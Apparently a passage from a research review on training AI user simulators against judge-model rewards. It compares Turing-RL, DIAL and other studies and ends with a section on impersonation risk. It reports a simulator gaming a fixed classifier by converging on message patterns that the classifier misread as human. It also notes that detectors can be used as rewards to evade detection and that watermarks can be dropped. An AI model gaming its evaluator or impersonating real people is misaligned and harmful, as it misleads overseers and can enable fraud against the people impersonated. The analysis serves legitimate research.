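The model that always answers tea earns more under every cap. Even with a cap of 4, a model that sometimes answers water loses reward whenever the person said tea, and it can't make up the loss elsewhere. The penalty for moving away from the starting model does little to prevent the model from always answering tea, because Wang and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001. With a cap of 5, tea earns 0.25 more than coffee on average, so in theory the optimal model would almost never answer coffee. Real training stops well before that point, and a judge given the user's history may sometimes score an unusual reply higher.

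Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether their model's replies became less varied. They generated one reply per test case, at temperatures of 0.4 for Reddit and 0.6 for chat, which narrow the distribution further. But they say they want a simulator to produce what the user could have said, which implies a range of replies. Testing that would require many model replies to the same message, and ideally several human replies for comparison.

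### How reliable are judge models?

Wang and colleagues compared human judges with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 users from each dataset. In most conditions, Sonnet identified the real reply at least as often as a majority vote of about six people. They take this as support for using Sonnet to evaluate simulators. However, Sonnet's task closely resembled the training judge's, so the two could share blind spots. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator may learn to exploit such blind spots.

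Other judge models are much less reliable. On the 557 Turing test games, GPT-4.1 picked the human 54% of the time and the open model GPT-OSS-120B only 40%. A reward from a judge that does worse than guessing would train a model to sound less human. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well with maximum reasoning and with none.

Judges can also be biased towards one answer. In *Human or Machine?*, several models labelled most of the spoken dialogues as human, and another labelled most of them as involving a machine. A judge that labels nearly everything as human gives nearly every reply the same reward, so the model being trained can learn very little from it.

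Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested several judges as rewards in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the user's side of real chatbot conversations, then used reinforcement learning to train it to convey every part of an assigned task. The versions in the table differ in the extra reward for sounding natural. A conversation passes if at least one of three detectors scores it as more likely to be real than simulated.

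| Reward for naturalness | Conversations that pass |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68% |
| None | 42% |
| Judge model's rating from 1 to 5 | 14% |
| Judge model's comparison with a real conversation | 25% |
| Classifier trained once | 11% |
| Classifier retrained every 25 steps | 72% |

Both judge models and the fixed classifier made the simulator less natural than having no naturalness reward. The model trained against the fixed classifier converged on a narrow range of message lengths and numbers of turns that the classifier reliably misclassified as human.

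These results seem to conflict with the success of Turing-RL. The judge in Turing-RL had each user's history and a detailed list of criteria, and it assessed single messages, while Gul and colleagues simulated whole conversations. Wang and colleagues also tested their results by asking people, while Gul and colleagues used detectors, which can pick up regularities across many conversations that a person reading one would miss.

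### Retraining the judge as the model changes

A retrained classifier can restore variety because it learns what the current model tends to say. If a drink has a human share p and a model share q, and the classifier sees equal numbers of human and model answers, its best estimate that an answer came from a person is

p / (p + q)

For the model that always answers tea, this is 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375 for tea and 1 for coffee and water. The missing answers now get a higher reward than tea. As the model gives them more often, their advantage shrinks, and once the model's distribution matches the human one, every drink gets 0.5.

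In practice, the classifier is imperfect and may change more slowly than the model. The 72% in the table also depends on a lenient standard, because fooling one detector in three is enough. Gul and colleagues ran a stricter test by training a separate detector for each simulator. On average, these detectors gave simulated conversations a 25% probability of being real before reinforcement learning and 9% after it, compared with 96% for real conversations. A detector trained on all the simulators also gave lower scores after reinforcement learning, and only Pangram, a general detector of AI text, gave higher ones. Retraining the classifier seems to have limited the damage from reinforcement learning more than it improved the match with people.

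*DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) had more success with simulated users of a mental health chatbot. In each of three rounds, they trained a new classifier on the latest simulator's conversations and found the messages that were easiest to identify as simulated. They sampled eight alternatives to each message and used DPO to favour the most convincing ones. Staff who knew the simulators picked the real conversation from a pair 67% of the time at the start and 55% after three rounds. With 100 pairs per version, some of this drop could be due to chance.

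Unlike the studies of HAL and Turing-RL, this one compared the variety of the simulator's output with people's. Ordinary fine-tuning had made the simulator repetitive, with distinct word pairs making up 73% of all word pairs in a conversation. Three rounds of training raised this to 84%, close to the human 87%, and raised the MAUVE score from 0.944 to 0.974. So rewarding a model for fooling a judge doesn't have to make its output less varied if the judge keeps learning.

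The simulator also became more useful for estimating how often the chatbot makes mistakes with real users. Zhu and colleagues tested 14 versions of the chatbot, and the correlation between their mistake rates with simulated users and with real users rose from 0.53 to 0.78.

### Rewarding a set of replies

A reward can also measure the spread directly. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) points out that standard GRPO scores each sample separately and ignores the distribution of the whole set. For survey questions, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, give each answer a reward of

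(human share of the answer) − (model's share of the answer)

This equals the average push that likelihood training gives each answer. Because it is a reward, developers can combine it with other rewards and let the model reason before answering.

Ma and colleagues calculated the share of people giving each answer separately for groups such as Republicans or women, and kept a running estimate of the model's shares. They trained Qwen3-4B on 174 Pew questions, using this reward together with one for predicting each respondent's answer. Compared with the prediction reward alone, the combination cut the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's and people's answers from 0.104 to 0.068 on the same questions with new respondents, and from 0.103 to 0.088 on new questions. Accuracy in predicting individuals' answers barely changed.

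Supervised fine-tuning on the response distributions came much closer to people's answers, with divergences of 0.008 and 0.031, but it captured little of how groups differ. On the original questions, the differences it produced between each group's answers and the overall answers had a correlation of only 0.08 with the real differences, compared with 0.33 for the combined reward. Giving every group the same overall distribution produced a divergence of 0.007 on those questions, so a low divergence was easy to achieve without capturing group differences. These results cover one small model and one survey panel.

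This reward requires a list of answers and many people's answers to each question, which conversations don't provide. Research on image generators suggests a version for free-form output. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) derives a reward from the maximum mean discrepancy. One part rewards an image for differing from the model's other images, and the other penalises it for being far from a reference set. With human replies as the reference set, a text version could be

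(average similarity to human replies) − (average similarity to the model's other replies)

If similarity is 1 for identical drinks and 0 for different ones, this equals the human share minus the model's share. For longer text, embeddings could supply the similarities, but the reward would then miss any difference the embeddings don't capture.

The harder problem is that a recorded conversation has only one real next message, so researchers would have to collect several people's replies to the same message or pool similar situations. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses pooling for evaluation. A model describes the user's behaviour in each of 700 real and simulated conversations, and the researchers compare embeddings of the descriptions. A reward based on pooled conversations could restore overall variety but still assign behaviours to users who wouldn't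 show them.

### Impersonation

A model trained to pass as a particular user can also be used to impersonate that user. Wang and colleagues warn that such models could fabricate messages in real people's names or expand fraud. Turing-RL needs only two to four of a user's earlier conversations, or two to six Reddit threads. The judge model scored it about the same when it received only a short description based on them. But the human judges were strangers who had just read a sample of the user's messages, and friends would probably be harder to fool.

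In response, Wang and colleagues say they used public or consented research data and intend the simulators for studying behaviour in aggregate. They call for watermarks and better detectors, and think the benefits outweigh the risks. But someone who runs an open model can leave out the watermark, and a developer can use a detector as the reward when training the next simulator. Gul and colleagues got the best detection when they trained the detector on conversations from the same simulator, and the target of a scam is unlikely to have those conversations.

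Hasan and colleagues concede that they have no direct way to prevent deliberate misuse of HAL. They argue that 16 readable traits let researchers see what the training rewards and avoid harmful traits. This helps well-meaning developers but doesn't stop anyone else. They have released their best model's weights, and training all seven of their models took only 48.5 hours of GPU time.

Jones and Bergen found that a good prompt can already make a general model pass as human in a short chat, so this training adds less to the risk from anonymous bots than it might seem to. The larger added risk probably comes from small models that imitate a particular person and run on private hardware, where no company can monitor their use.
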